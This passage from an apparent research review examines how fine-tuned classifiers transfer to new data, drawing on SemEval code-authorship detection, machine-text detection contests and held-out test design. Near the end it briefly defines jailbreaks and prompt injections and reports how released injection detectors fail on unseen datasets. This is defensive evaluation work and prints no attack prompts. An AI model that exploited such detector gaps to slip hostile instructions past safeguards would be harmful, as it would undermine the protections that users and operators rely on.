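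For linear models with good features and a badly initialised head, Kumar and colleagues proved that this error is present throughout training, so stopping early cannot avoid it. They also checked the mechanism in an image classifier, where fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as predicted, but only by 11%, so they also move a good deal in a real network.

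### Training the head first

The remedy is to freeze the encoder, train the head until it fits, and only then fine-tune the whole model. By the time the encoder starts to change, the errors and gradients are small. In the same image classifier, the features then moved 17 to 19 times less. The extra stage adds little computation because it trains only a linear head.

Kumar and colleagues compared the procedures on ten shifted image datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. In DomainNet, the models trained on sketches and had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as the training data.

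| Procedure | Familiar data, average | Ten shifted datasets, average | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Train only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

All of these results come from image models, so they do not show how much a text or code classifier would gain. The advantage of freezing the encoder also depends on good pre-trained features and a large shift. With a weaker pre-trained encoder, ordinary fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted data, compared with 66% for head-only training.

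Training the head first can protect good features, but it does not make the head choose the ones that transfer, so it may not be enough for Task 13. The theory assumes that the training data are enough to find the right head once the features are good. But a plot in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* shows that UniXcoder's embeddings already separate human-written from machine-written validation snippets into distinct clusters before any fine-tuning. If accidental regularities of contest code cause part of that separation, a head trained on the frozen encoder will use them too. This probably happened to Yotkova and colleagues, whose GraphCodeBERT embeddings failed on the test sample although the encoder seems to have been frozen.

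### Reusing the language-model head

A generative model can also be fine-tuned without a random head, because it already has an output layer that gives a probability to every token. The developer phrases the task as a question and uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as class scores. This is called pattern-based fine-tuning. Berdichevsky and colleagues did this with the tokens "0" and "1".

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, reusing the pretrained language-modelling head. They trained on 16 labelled examples from RTE or MNLI and tested both in-domain and on the part of HANS that targets word overlap. For models trained on RTE, the reused head gave better overall results than a random one, both in-domain and on HANS. More training data raised the smallest models' in-domain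 accuracy, but they still did badly on HANS. When fine-tuned on MNLI, the three largest models did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI in most runs.

Those results are inflated because Mosbach and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its score on HANS. When they chose by in-domain score, only the largest models did well. They found that 50 random HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints of OPT-13B from bad ones, because accuracy on HANS varied widely during training. A score on 50 examples can have a standard error of 7 percentage points, so it would not separate checkpoints of similar quality.

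In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also kept the original head but used larger training sets, of 2,000 to 6,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one dataset per task and tested it on others. For example, they trained a model to judge sentiment in Amazon reviews, then tested it on film and restaurant reviews. On new datasets, the fine-tuned classifiers beat the original model at detecting paraphrases and at natural language inference, and at best matched it on sentiment. Models fine-tuned to write summaries or questions did worse than the original on new datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers better because the possible answers are the same in every domain.

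The comparison is with the original model, so the result shows that fine-tuning helped on new data, but not that the validation–test gap was small. The training sets may also have helped. The paraphrase data came from PAWS, whose makers designed it so that a model could not succeed by simple word matching.

Boglioni and colleagues note that these text results are not directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues, because the models use different heads. Keeping the original head does not guarantee that a model will generalize. The OPT-30B model that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned kept its original head and still scored at chance on PAWS, and the Qwen3-8B model that Berdichevsky and colleagues fine-tuned kept its head and scored 0.450 on Task 13. Skurla and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a new classification head and reached 0.698 after moving the threshold.

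### How much to train, and on what

The Task 13 systems trained for very different lengths of time. In the table, the number of updates is the number of examples divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs. For Ispas and Nisioi, the figure is for one of their three models.

| System | Examples | Epochs | Learning rate | Updates | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdichevsky and colleagues: Qwen2.5-72B | 55,350 | 1 | 0.000005 | about 865 | 0.789 |
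| Ispas and Nisioi: CodeBERT | up to 160,000 | 1 | 0.00002 | up to 5,000 | 0.737 |
| Skurla and colleagues: Gemma-3-27B | up to 40,000 | up to 3 | 0.00002 | up to 120,000 | 0.698 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues: Qwen3-8B | 55,350 | 1 | 0.000005 | about 865 | 0.450 |
| Khamitov: ModernBERT | 60,000 | 3 | 0.00002 | about 11,000 | 0.243 (sample) |

The top three rows suggest that gentler training transfers better. Berdichevsky and colleagues chose a low learning rate and a single epoch to keep the model close to its pre-trained state. They observed that training beyond one epoch consistently lowered test scores, in addition to the harm from higher learning rates mentioned earlier. They give no figures for either effect, so it is unclear how much of the 0.789 depends on these settings.

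Gentle training is not enough on its own, since the Qwen3-8B row uses the same recipe as the top row. That model scored 0.991 on validation data after about 865 small updates, so it had already learned whatever separates the classes in contest code. This fits the earlier blank-line example, in which the model learns the strongest cue fastest. Stopping early limits the damage to other features but may come too late to stop the model from learning a shortcut.

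Balancing the languages changes which cues work during training. Berdichevsky and colleagues drew 9,225 examples for each combination of language and label, because the official data contain only that many human-written Java snippets. This discarded 89% of the training data and cut Python's share from 91.5% to a third. A rule that long code is machine-written works for most snippets in the full data, but it fails for two of the three languages in the balanced data, because machine-written C++ and Java are shorter on average than the human-written kind. A cue that all three languages share still works after balancing. Berdichevsky and colleagues report that unbalanced data gave lower test scores in preliminary experiments, but they again give no figures. Khamitov also trained ModernBERT on balanced languages.

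Discarding training data can lower scores when domains resemble each other. Calderon and colleagues found that more training data from the source domain improved scores on both familiar and new domains, and that in classification tasks it also narrowed the gap between them. They studied natural domains such as product categories, where much of what a model learns in one domain also holds in another.

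All three large models in the table used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For each original matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices A and B, and the model uses W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Berdichevsky and colleagues chose LoRA partly to reduce overfitting. Mosbach and colleagues, however, found that it did about as well as training all the parameters, both in-domain and on HANS. Its clearest benefit is that it needs less hardware, which let Berdichevsky and colleagues fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors. A model can probably still learn a shortcut at a rank of 16, since the shortcut may need only one direction in the feature space.

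### Whether larger models transfer better

Mosbach and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models did better on HANS. Calderon and colleagues found the same for encoders of up to 435 million parameters, with larger models showing smaller drops between domains in classification tasks. On Task 13, Berdichevsky and colleagues saw test scores rise with size across their three models, which they attribute to larger models keeping more of their pre-trained knowledge. Only two of the three, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, belong to the same family. The larger one scored 0.31 higher, but each score comes from one reported recipe and apparently one run.

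Skurla and colleagues found no such trend. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder in four sizes, and at the default threshold the test scores were:

| Parameters | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.495 |
| 7 billion | 0.578 |
| 14 billion | 0.545 |
| 32 billion | 0.517 |

The threshold makes this comparison hard to interpret. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose to 0.638 at a threshold of 1.0, but Skurla and colleagues report no score at that threshold for the other three sizes. The larger models may rank snippets better but be more overconfident. Large models may also lose their advantage under harsher training, since Skurla and colleagues used four times the learning rate of Berdichevsky and colleagues and up to about 140 times as many updates. Nobody has tested either explanation by training several sizes under both recipes.

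Among small encoders, size seems to matter little. In Ispas and Nisioi's system, CodeT5+ with 220 million parameters scored 0.727 and CodeBERT with 125 million scored 0.737. They conclude that the pre-training objective matters more than size, but they used only one random seed per model, so a difference of 0.01 is not enough to rank them.

### Changing the loss to discourage shortcuts

The usual classification loss rewards any cue that predicts the label. Some systems add or substitute a loss that makes narrow cues less attractive.

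Khamitov replaced the classification loss of ModernBERT with a triplet loss, which trains the distances between embeddings. For each snippet in a batch, called the anchor a, the method finds the most distant snippet of the same class, p*, and the nearest snippet of the other class, n*. The loss is

L = max(0, m + d(a, p*) − d(a, n*))

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m, here 0.3, is the margin by which the other class should be farther away. If the farthest snippet of the same class is at 0.9 and the nearest of the other class is at 0.8, the loss is 0.4.

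This could plausibly help. Suppose an accidental cue predicts the correct class for 99% of the snippets. An ordinary loss averages over the batch, so the exceptions have little effect. Khamitov's batches held eight snippets of each class, so about 15% of them would contain at least one exception. In such a batch, the exception lies close to the wrong class and far from its own, so it appears in every anchor's triplet. Those batches push strongly against the cue, although the other 85% still reinforce it.

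ModernBERT's score on the labelled test sample rose from 0.243 to 0.486. Khamitov concludes that the triplet loss recovers much of the lost performance, but the comparison changed other things as well:

| | Direct classifier | Triplet version |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | Linear head | Separate support vector machine |
| Decision threshold | Default | Tuned |
| Maximum input | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
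| Epochs | 3 | 5 |

Tuning the threshold could alone explain most of the gain. Khamitov reports that tuning added between 0.15 and 0.23 wherever the thesis applied it, and the whole improvement here is 0.243. The final score is also just under 0.5, which a system can reach by guessing "machine" at the right rate. So these figures do not show that the triplet loss taught the model anything that transfers.

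*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes a consistency loss, which penalises a model for changing its answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter. The team trained UniXcoder on each snippet along with altered copies. In the masked copy, the markers ID, STR and NUM replace all names, strings and numbers, so "total = price * 1.2" becomes "ID = ID * NUM". The mixed copy may contain stray fragments of ordinary text, which the team inserted with a probability of 40% to imitate the mixed snippets in the test. The full loss is

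L = L_CE + λ·SymKL(p, q_masked) + (λ/2)·SymKL(p, q_mixed)

L_CE is the usual classification loss, p is the model's prediction for the original snippet, each q is its prediction for a copy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SymKL is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If p and q stand for the probability of "machine", it works out to

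SymKL = (p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

Suppose the snippet is machine-written, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.99 on the original but only 0.60 on the masked copy. The classification loss on the original is 0.01, while SymKL is 0.39 × 4.19, or 1.63. Unless λ is tiny, the model can lower its loss a lot by relying less on names and literals.

The penalty works only against cues that the masking removes. If the model relies on indentation or on a blank line at the end of the file, it makes the same prediction for the original and the masked copy, and SymKL is zero. The loss could push a model towards such formatting cues, because relying on them lowers both terms.

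The team also masked a random 15% of the tokens, prepended a short description of each snippet's structure, and averaged the predictions for all three versions at test time. Its ablations cover only some of these changes. Removing the consistency terms lowered the validation score from 99.3 to 98.8, and the team expects a larger effect on the test score. The validation drop is weak evidence for this, because a component that made the model give up cues specific to the training data should, if anything, lower the validation score. Submitting each reduced version to Kaggle would have answered the question. Berdichevsky and colleagues scored another checkpoint this way after the competition.

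### What separates the two CodeBERTs

Ispas and Nisioi changed nearly everything around the encoder. Their recipe included:

- balanced sampling of languages and labels, with models that each left out one language
- removal of the Markdown marks around code, a known leak in the training data
- random edits during training, which deleted comments from 10% of snippets, masked strings and numbers in 15%, and dropped the opening block of licence text and imports in 10%
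- one epoch of training, with slightly softened labels
- scoring of long files in overlapping pieces of 900 characters
- thresholds chosen on left-out languages and difficult examples

To handle the longer test snippets, Ispas and Nisioi split each long file into at most six pieces and scored each one. They then averaged the mean of the scores without the highest and lowest and the mean of the two highest. This still leaves gaps in coverage, because CodeBERT read at most 128 tokens per piece, and 900 characters of code usually take more than that.

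The low rate of comment deletion may also matter. Comments are among the few cues that transfer to the Task 13 test, so deleting them all would remove a useful signal. Deleting them from one snippet in ten only discourages the model from relying on them completely.

No ablation separates these components, as Ispas and Nisioi acknowledge. The thresholds are a strong candidate for explaining the result, because Skurla and colleagues gained 0.22 with Gemma by moving the threshold alone. But 0.737 is far above the 0.5 achievable by guessing, so the training changes or the scoring of pieces probably improved the ranking too. Until someone removes the components one at a time, with several random seeds, the safest way to repeat the result is to copy the whole method.

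### Fine-tuned and prompted models

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and ask a general-purpose model instead. Berdichevsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on Task 13, using the same prompt. "Zero-shot" means the model saw no labelled examples.

| Model | Zero-shot, validation | Zero-shot, test | Fine-tuned, validation | Fine-tuned, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.523 | 0.436 | 0.991 | 0.450 |
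| Qwen3-32B | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.359 | 0.449 | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.672 | 0.591 | – | – |

Zero-shot validation and test scores differ by at most 0.09, in either direction. A prompted model has not adapted to the contest solutions, so its validation score is a fair guide to its test score. After fine-tuning, this no longer holds for any of the three models, and the smallest gains only 0.014 on the test.

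Fine-tuning did improve the larger models, since both end far above 0.5, but their zero-shot scores understate what they could do. Qwen2.5-72B labelled 98% of the validation snippets human-written, and its zero-shot test score is about what it would get by labelling every snippet that way. A different threshold might have raised that score without any training. Qwen3-Next-80B, which Skurla and colleagues' software could not fine-tune, scored 0.591 from the prompt alone. Only one of the eight models they did fine-tune scored higher at the default threshold, with 0.596.

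Calderon and colleagues made the same comparison across many tasks, with four worked examples in the prompt. For a prompted model, a domain is new when those examples come from a different domain than the test question. The table gives average F1 scores for the best fine-tuned encoder and for GPT-4.

| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain |
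|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Opinions on single features | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

Fine-tuning kept its lead over prompting in new domains on two of the tasks and lost it on the other two. On opinions about single features, a lead of 23 points disappeared. In each case the prompted model's score hardly depended on the domain of its examples. These models date from 2023 or earlier and have since been replaced, but the Qwen table shows the same pattern.

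The comparison also mixes the effect of the method with that of model size, because the fine-tuned encoders were far smaller than GPT-4. Mosbach and colleagues removed this difference by fine-tuning and prompting the same OPT models with 16 examples from RTE. On HANS, fine-tuning beat prompting by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 at 13 billion, and the two were about level at 30 billion. So leaving the weights unchanged does not by itself make prompting transfer better.

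A more recent controlled study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025), suggests the opposite for a different kind of task. It gave large models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested whether they could generalise from it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Generalisation from fine-tuning improved when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the same information in its prompt.

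That remedy suits learning facts, but a similar idea did not help classifiers. Yang and colleagues put worked examples before each training input during fine-tuning. For writing tasks, this kept the weights closer to the original ones and improved results on new datasets. For classification, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect the model learned to copy a label from the examples instead of using the input.

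### Averaging the old and new weights

Kumar and colleagues also mention a way to combine the two models directly. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) averaged the weights of a fine-tuned image model with those of the original, and this softened the trade-off between familiar and shifted data. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned set, the averaged model uses

θ = (1 − a)·θ₀ + a·θ₁

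for some a between 0 and 1. With LoRA this takes no extra training, because the developer only has to multiply the added matrices by a. It makes most sense for a model that kept its original head, since the original weights are then a working classifier, like the zero-shot Qwen models. With a new head, there is no earlier version of the head to average with.

None of the five Task 13 systems in the training table above used weight averaging. Berdichevsky and colleagues could have used it, because they had a LoRA model with its original head and a zero-shot version that behaves similarly on familiar and new data. Choosing *a* is difficult, though. Ordinary validation data would almost certainly favour a value close to 1, because the fine-tuned model scores 0.99 there and the original about 0.5. A developer would have to choose *a* using left-out languages or a few labelled examples from the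 target.

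## Designing and reading a held-out test

A held-out test scores a model on data that played no part in choosing its fine-tuning recipe. How to interpret that score depends on what the organiser held out, what the teams knew beforehand, how often they could submit, and which baseline and metric the organiser used. Three competitions on detecting machine-written prose differed so much on these points that their winning scores alone give opposite impressions of how well detectors work.

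### What the organisers held out

In the English track of *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), the training texts came from five sources (Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv and peer reviews) and four text generators. The development set kept the five sources, but all its machine text came from BLOOMz, a generator absent from training. The test set moved to a new domain, student essays from the OUTFOX collection, and added GPT-4 as a generator.

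Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, merged three existing collections, removed repeated texts and split the rest at random, 70% for training and 30% for development. They took two further sets, "dev-test" and the final test, from other collections. As baselines, they fine-tuned RoBERTa for English and XLM-R for many languages, and measured the accuracy of each on all three sets:

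| Data | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Development (random split) | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Dev-test (other collections) | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Test (other collections again) | 74.9% | 74.7% |

Each column shows one model, so the entire drop of about 21 points comes from the change of data. A team that had seen only the first row would have expected 4 errors in 100, but the model made 25.

Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, tested only whether one detector can handle many generators and domains if it has seen all of them in training. They used RAID, a benchmark with 11 generators, 8 domains and 11 "adversarial attacks", which are automatic edits, such as misspellings or paraphrases, that make machine text harder to detect. The test set has 200 new human-written documents per domain and machine-written versions of them, but no new generators or domains.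 The winning detector found 99.4% of the unedited machine text at a false positive rate of 5%. The winner of Task 1's English track had a macro-F1 of 0.831.

Dugan and colleagues argue that the closed setting matters in practice because a commercial detector mostly processes text from a few popular models in a few high-risk domains, such as essays and news. That is reasonable as long as the detector's makers keep collecting text from current models. RAID's generators range from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 2, so a detector trained only on RAID would now be used mostly on text from generators missing from its training data. Dugan and colleagues warn that good results in their setting do not imply good results on unseen models.

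Holding out a domain also takes more than choosing a new genre. Task 1's English test includes essays from IELTS, an English-language exam, which the organisers count as in-domain because the training data already had student essays. Their baseline classified 63.4% of the IELTS texts correctly, against 92.2% of the peer reviews, another genre from the training data. They attribute the gap to native speakers having written the training essays and second-language speakers the test essays. A genre label doesn't show whether a test is hard, so readers need separate scores for each source.

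### What the teams knew, and how often they could submit

In Task 3, the teams knew everything except the test articles. They had the training data for about six weeks, the code that produced the attacks, and links to the sources of the human text. In Task 8, the organisers kept the new test domain and generator secret until the test phase.

Task 1 was in between, because teams could read the dev-test texts during development but got the labels only when the test phase began. All 13,371 human texts in this set come from RAID and all 19,186 machine texts come from a different collection, so a model trained on the set could separate the two classes by learning the formatting of each collection.

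Rules on submissions matter because every score a team gets back contains a little information about the test labels. Suppose a team has no detector at all and submits random labels k times on a test with n examples and equal classes. Some submissions will be right slightly more than half the time. The team flips the labels in those that scored below half, then takes a majority vote over all k. For small gains, the vote beats 50% on that test set by about

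√(k/n) / π

With 100 submissions, a team can gain 10 percentage points from pure noise on a test of 1,000 examples, but only 1.2 points on a test of 73,941, the size of Task 1's English test. A team that exploits that noise by accident, by keeping whatever raises its score, should gain less. A large test set and a limit on submissions are both good defences.

In Task 8, teams could make unlimited submissions on the development set and see the results on a live leaderboard. On the test set, they could submit several runs over about three weeks, but they got no feedback and only the latest run counted. Without feedback, a team cannot overfit to the test labels. Task 1 capped the number of test submissions.

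This kind of overfitting often appears to be small in real competitions. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which came from separate test data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The re-tests of SQuAD and CoNLL-2003 described earlier are consistent with this finding.

This is reassuring only about adaptation to particular test examples. Kaggle's public and final test data usually come from the same pool, so comparing scores on them does not measure performance on new domains. A leaderboard can be free of such adaptation and still rank teams on data unlike any found in actual use. Repeated submissions cannot explain the 21-point fall of Task 1's baseline, since the organisers trained that model themselves and picked its checkpoint on the development set.

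### Baselines and metrics

Only 15 of about 125 teams in Task 8's English track beat the organisers' baseline, which had an accuracy of 88.5%. The winning team, Genaios, got 96.9%. The overview paper concludes that Subtask A was relatively easy and that all systems improved on the baseline, but its own results table contradicts this, so it helps to read the table before the conclusion.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. The test had 18,000 machine-written and 16,272 human-written essays. The team ranked 62nd had an accuracy of 75.4%, a recall of 99.4% and a precision of 68.2%, which implies that it wrongly flagged 51% of the human essays. The winner wrongly flagged 4.4% of them. Another team had a recall of exactly 100% and an accuracy of 52.5%, the share of machine-written essays in the test, so it must have labelled every essay "machine".

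The development set may have encouraged this. Its only machine text came from BLOOMz, which the M4 experiments showed that detectors trained on other generators tend to miss. Tuning a detector to catch more BLOOMz text would probably also make it more likely to flag any unfamiliar text, including the essays. The overview does not test this explanation, but organisers could reduce the risk by holding out several generators for development instead of one.

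The simplest baseline is to give every text the same answer, and Task 1 shows why a reader should calculate its score for each part of a test. The MixSet part has 2,886 machine texts and 600 human texts, so always answering "machine" scores 82.8%. The 14 teams that beat the task's baseline overall scored between 47.2% and 66.7% on MixSet. The team in last place scored 82.3%. Wang and colleagues call such scores remarkable, but they almost certainly come from detectors that flag nearly every text as machine-written. In the multilingual track, 18 of the 25 ranked teams and the track's baseline all scored exactly 52.9% on the Italian texts, which is hard to explain unless they gave nearly every Italian text the same label.

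Task 3 avoided these problems by fixing the false positive rate. For each detector and each domain, the organisers searched for the threshold at which the detector flags 5% of the human test documents, then measured recall on machine text at that threshold. This removes the effect of the class mix, which in RAID is roughly 40 machine texts to each human one. It also removes any loss from a misplaced threshold, which accounted for most of the loss on MAGE's unseen domains. Users can't tune the threshold for each domain this way, because they must fix a single threshold in advance, without labelled human texts from future domains.

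The 5% false positive rate is an estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 points when each domain has 200 human documents, so the true rate at the chosen threshold could easily be 3% or 7%. An organiser could keep the metric and also fix a single threshold before the test, then report recall and false positive rate at that threshold in every domain. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much of a detector's loss comes from its threshold.

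High scores can also come from shortcuts in the benchmark itself. Dugan and colleagues found that every machine-written recipe they inspected had numbered steps and no human-written recipe did. When they removed the worst cases and retrained a RoBERTa model, its score fell only from 92.67 to 89.67, and they say they do not yet know whether such artifacts explain the high scores. In their slides for the workshop, they wrote that they had meant RAID to be challenging and had not expected anyone to pass 99%. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether a single detector can handle many known domains and generators.

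### Reading the winning paper

*Leidos at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Edikala, Katsios and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning team's systems and concludes in its abstract that transformer-based models are robust detectors of machine-generated text. The paper contains three kinds of evidence for this, which differ a lot in strength.

The official result is the strongest. Edikala and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of DistilRoBERTa, a small encoder. Two versions separate human from machine text, and two predict which of the 11 generators wrote a text, with "human" as a twelfth class. In one version of each kind, the loss for each class is weighted by N/(C·nᵢ), where N is the number of examples, C the number of classes and nᵢ the size of the class. With 40 machine texts per human one, a mistake on a human text then counts 40 times as much in the two-class version. All four detectors passed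 99% recall on unedited text. (The paper says they took first to fourth place, but the organisers' table has another team's system, Pangram, in second place.)

The team also tested its detectors on 400,000 texts drawn at random from RAID's training data. The table compares recall at a 5% false positive rate on those texts and on the official test, both including attacked texts:

| Detector | Team's own test | Official test |
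|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| Two classes, weighted | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Twelve classes | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| Twelve classes, weighted | 99.2% | 97.7% |

All the scores are higher on the own test than on the official test, where the share of missed texts roughly doubles or triples. This is probably because RAID contains many versions of each article, from different generators and with different attacks. The own test was drawn at random, so some versions of an article can be in training and others in the test, while the organisers held out whole articles for the official test. The plain two-class and twelve-class detectors are also level on the own test but almost two points apart on the official test.

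The claim about unseen domains and generators rests on a third test, which the paper calls zero-shot. The team took the training and development data of Task 1 and drew up to 10,000 texts per generator, plus 9,999 human texts. Its best detector did well throughout, which is real evidence of some transfer, since the model had trained only on RAID. But there are several reasons to discount it:

- The introduction mentions 41 unseen generators, but only 14 generator entries remain after the team dropped the small ones. Five of those (Cohere, Davinci, GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) correspond to generators in RAID.
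- Several of Task 1's sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv abstracts, are also RAID domains.
- The team set the threshold on the test data, at 5% false positives. It concedes that in practice thresholds are fixed during training.
- It did not use Task 1's final test set, on which a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell to 74.9%.

Edikala and colleagues also caution that generators trained on overlapping data may write alike, so a detector could recognise a common pattern but fail on a truly different generator. The competition result supports the claim that a small fine-tuned encoder can recognise text from known generators in known domains, even after known attacks. Showing that the encoder is robust would require a test with new sources and a threshold fixed beforehand.

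### Whether newer benchmarks close the gap

Newer benchmarks measure the gap more strictly, but so far it has not closed. *CoDet-M4* (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025) collected about 500,000 code snippets in Python, Java and C++ and split them 8:1:1. A fine-tuned UniXcoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.987 on the test split. On *AICD Bench*, which comes from an overlapping team and has a training set of similar size in the same three languages, UniXcoder scored 0.255.

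The training sets differ, so the comparison is rough. But the random split in *CoDet-M4* was easier than it looks, for a reason that anyone can check from its table of counts. In the test part, 92% of the LeetCode snippets are machine-written, while 78% of the CodeForces snippets and 71% of the GitHub snippets are human-written. A rule that knew only which website a snippet came from would be right 80% of the time. Recognising the website is much easier than recognising the author, and the skill is worthless on code from anywhere else. (The same paper also has separate tests on unseen generators, domains and languages, which are the ones to read for this purpose.)

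Orel and colleagues looked for such cues in the detectors they trained for *AICD Bench* by analysing which input tokens drove the predictions. They found a strong bias towards competitive programming boilerplate, such as "#include" lines and the "class Solution" wrapper that LeetCode requires. Outside contest code, ordinary explanatory words often caused the detectors to wrongly label code as machine-written. The team plans a private test split with hidden labels, because developers will otherwise tune their models to the public split and the benchmark will saturate.

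Most benchmarks have models write what Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) call generic text, such as a whole article on a topic. *TSM-Bench* uses the narrower jobs that Wikipedia editors give models. The models write or continue a paragraph from retrieved sources, summarise an article, or rewrite a biased passage neutrally. The data have as many human as machine texts, so guessing scores 50%.

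Four ready-made detectors scored above 93% on generic articles but between 47% and 73% on the editing tasks. Quaremba and colleagues then fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on each kind of data and tested it on the others, including news and reviews. When trained on generic text, it scored between 92.8% and 100% on the kind it had trained on but at most 73.3% on the editing tasks, even when both came from Wikipedia. When trained on the English editing tasks, it averaged 89.7% across all the English test sets, including the generic ones.

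This asymmetry is the most useful result in the newer work because developers can act on it. The model trained on generic Wikipedia text relied heavily on section formatting, such as the "==" marks around headings. In the editing tasks, the machine text resembles the human text more closely, so such superficial cues separate the classes less well and the model has to learn others.

But hard training data was not enough by itself. mDeBERTa was trained on one English editing task at a time and tested on the others. It averaged 72.1% after training on summarisation, 60.5% after introductory paragraphs, and close to chance after either of the other two. Quaremba and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of tasks. Their out-of-domain experiment supports this, since its training data was balanced between two of the tasks.

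### Beyond machine-written content

Detecting machine-written text may be a special case, because the generators keep changing and the differences between human and machine text are subtle. Classifiers of malicious prompts are a good comparison. They protect systems built on language models by flagging jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or web page that a model reads).

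Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets containing 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts and trained a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, and 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other base models, the same comparison showed drops of between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

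Accuracy on a dataset's official test split, which many papers would call held-out, can be much higher when the classifier has trained on the rest of that dataset. On the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5% with that training and 69.1% without it. On the safeguard dataset, the two figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The size of the gap depends heavily on the dataset, and an average over datasets hides this variation.

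Part of the cause is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset reveals the label. A simple classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin is cautious about this explanation, though, because removing the 14 features that looked most like dataset shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, as other features made up for them, and the gap was at least as large on the datasets that contain both classes. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or training against a dataset classifier, changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

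Fomin's classifiers sit on top of a frozen model, which limits the comparison with fine-tuning. The pooled AUROC limits it too, because it ranks prompts using scores from a different classifier for each left-out dataset. If those classifiers score on different scales, the pooled figure falls even when each one ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy figures for single datasets don't have this problem, and they fall too.

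Fomin also tested two released detectors that developers had fine-tuned from DeBERTa, and they failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it caught 8% of the indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests, which it may not have been designed to catch. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), another study of released injection detectors, describes a stricter protocol that would expose both failures. This protocol, the Gate AI evaluation, removes duplicates across datasets, leaves out one dataset at a time and keeps a single threshold set for a low false positive rate, which is close to the conditions a user of such a detector faces.

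Scores have also fallen sharply in software-vulnerability detection, where a model labels a function as vulnerable or safe. In 2024, Yangruibo Ding and colleagues built a dataset called PrimeVul with more accurate labels, no duplicates, and test functions newer than the training functions. A code model with 7 billion parameters scored an F1 of 68.26% on an older dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul. About 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would score about 6%. Unlike Fomin's test, this one does not leave out a whole dataset, and the drop has several causes, including that vulnerable functions are much rarer in PrimeVul. Organisers can still copy the split by date, which is easy when the data carry timestamps and is useful because every deployed classifier will face data newer than its training data.
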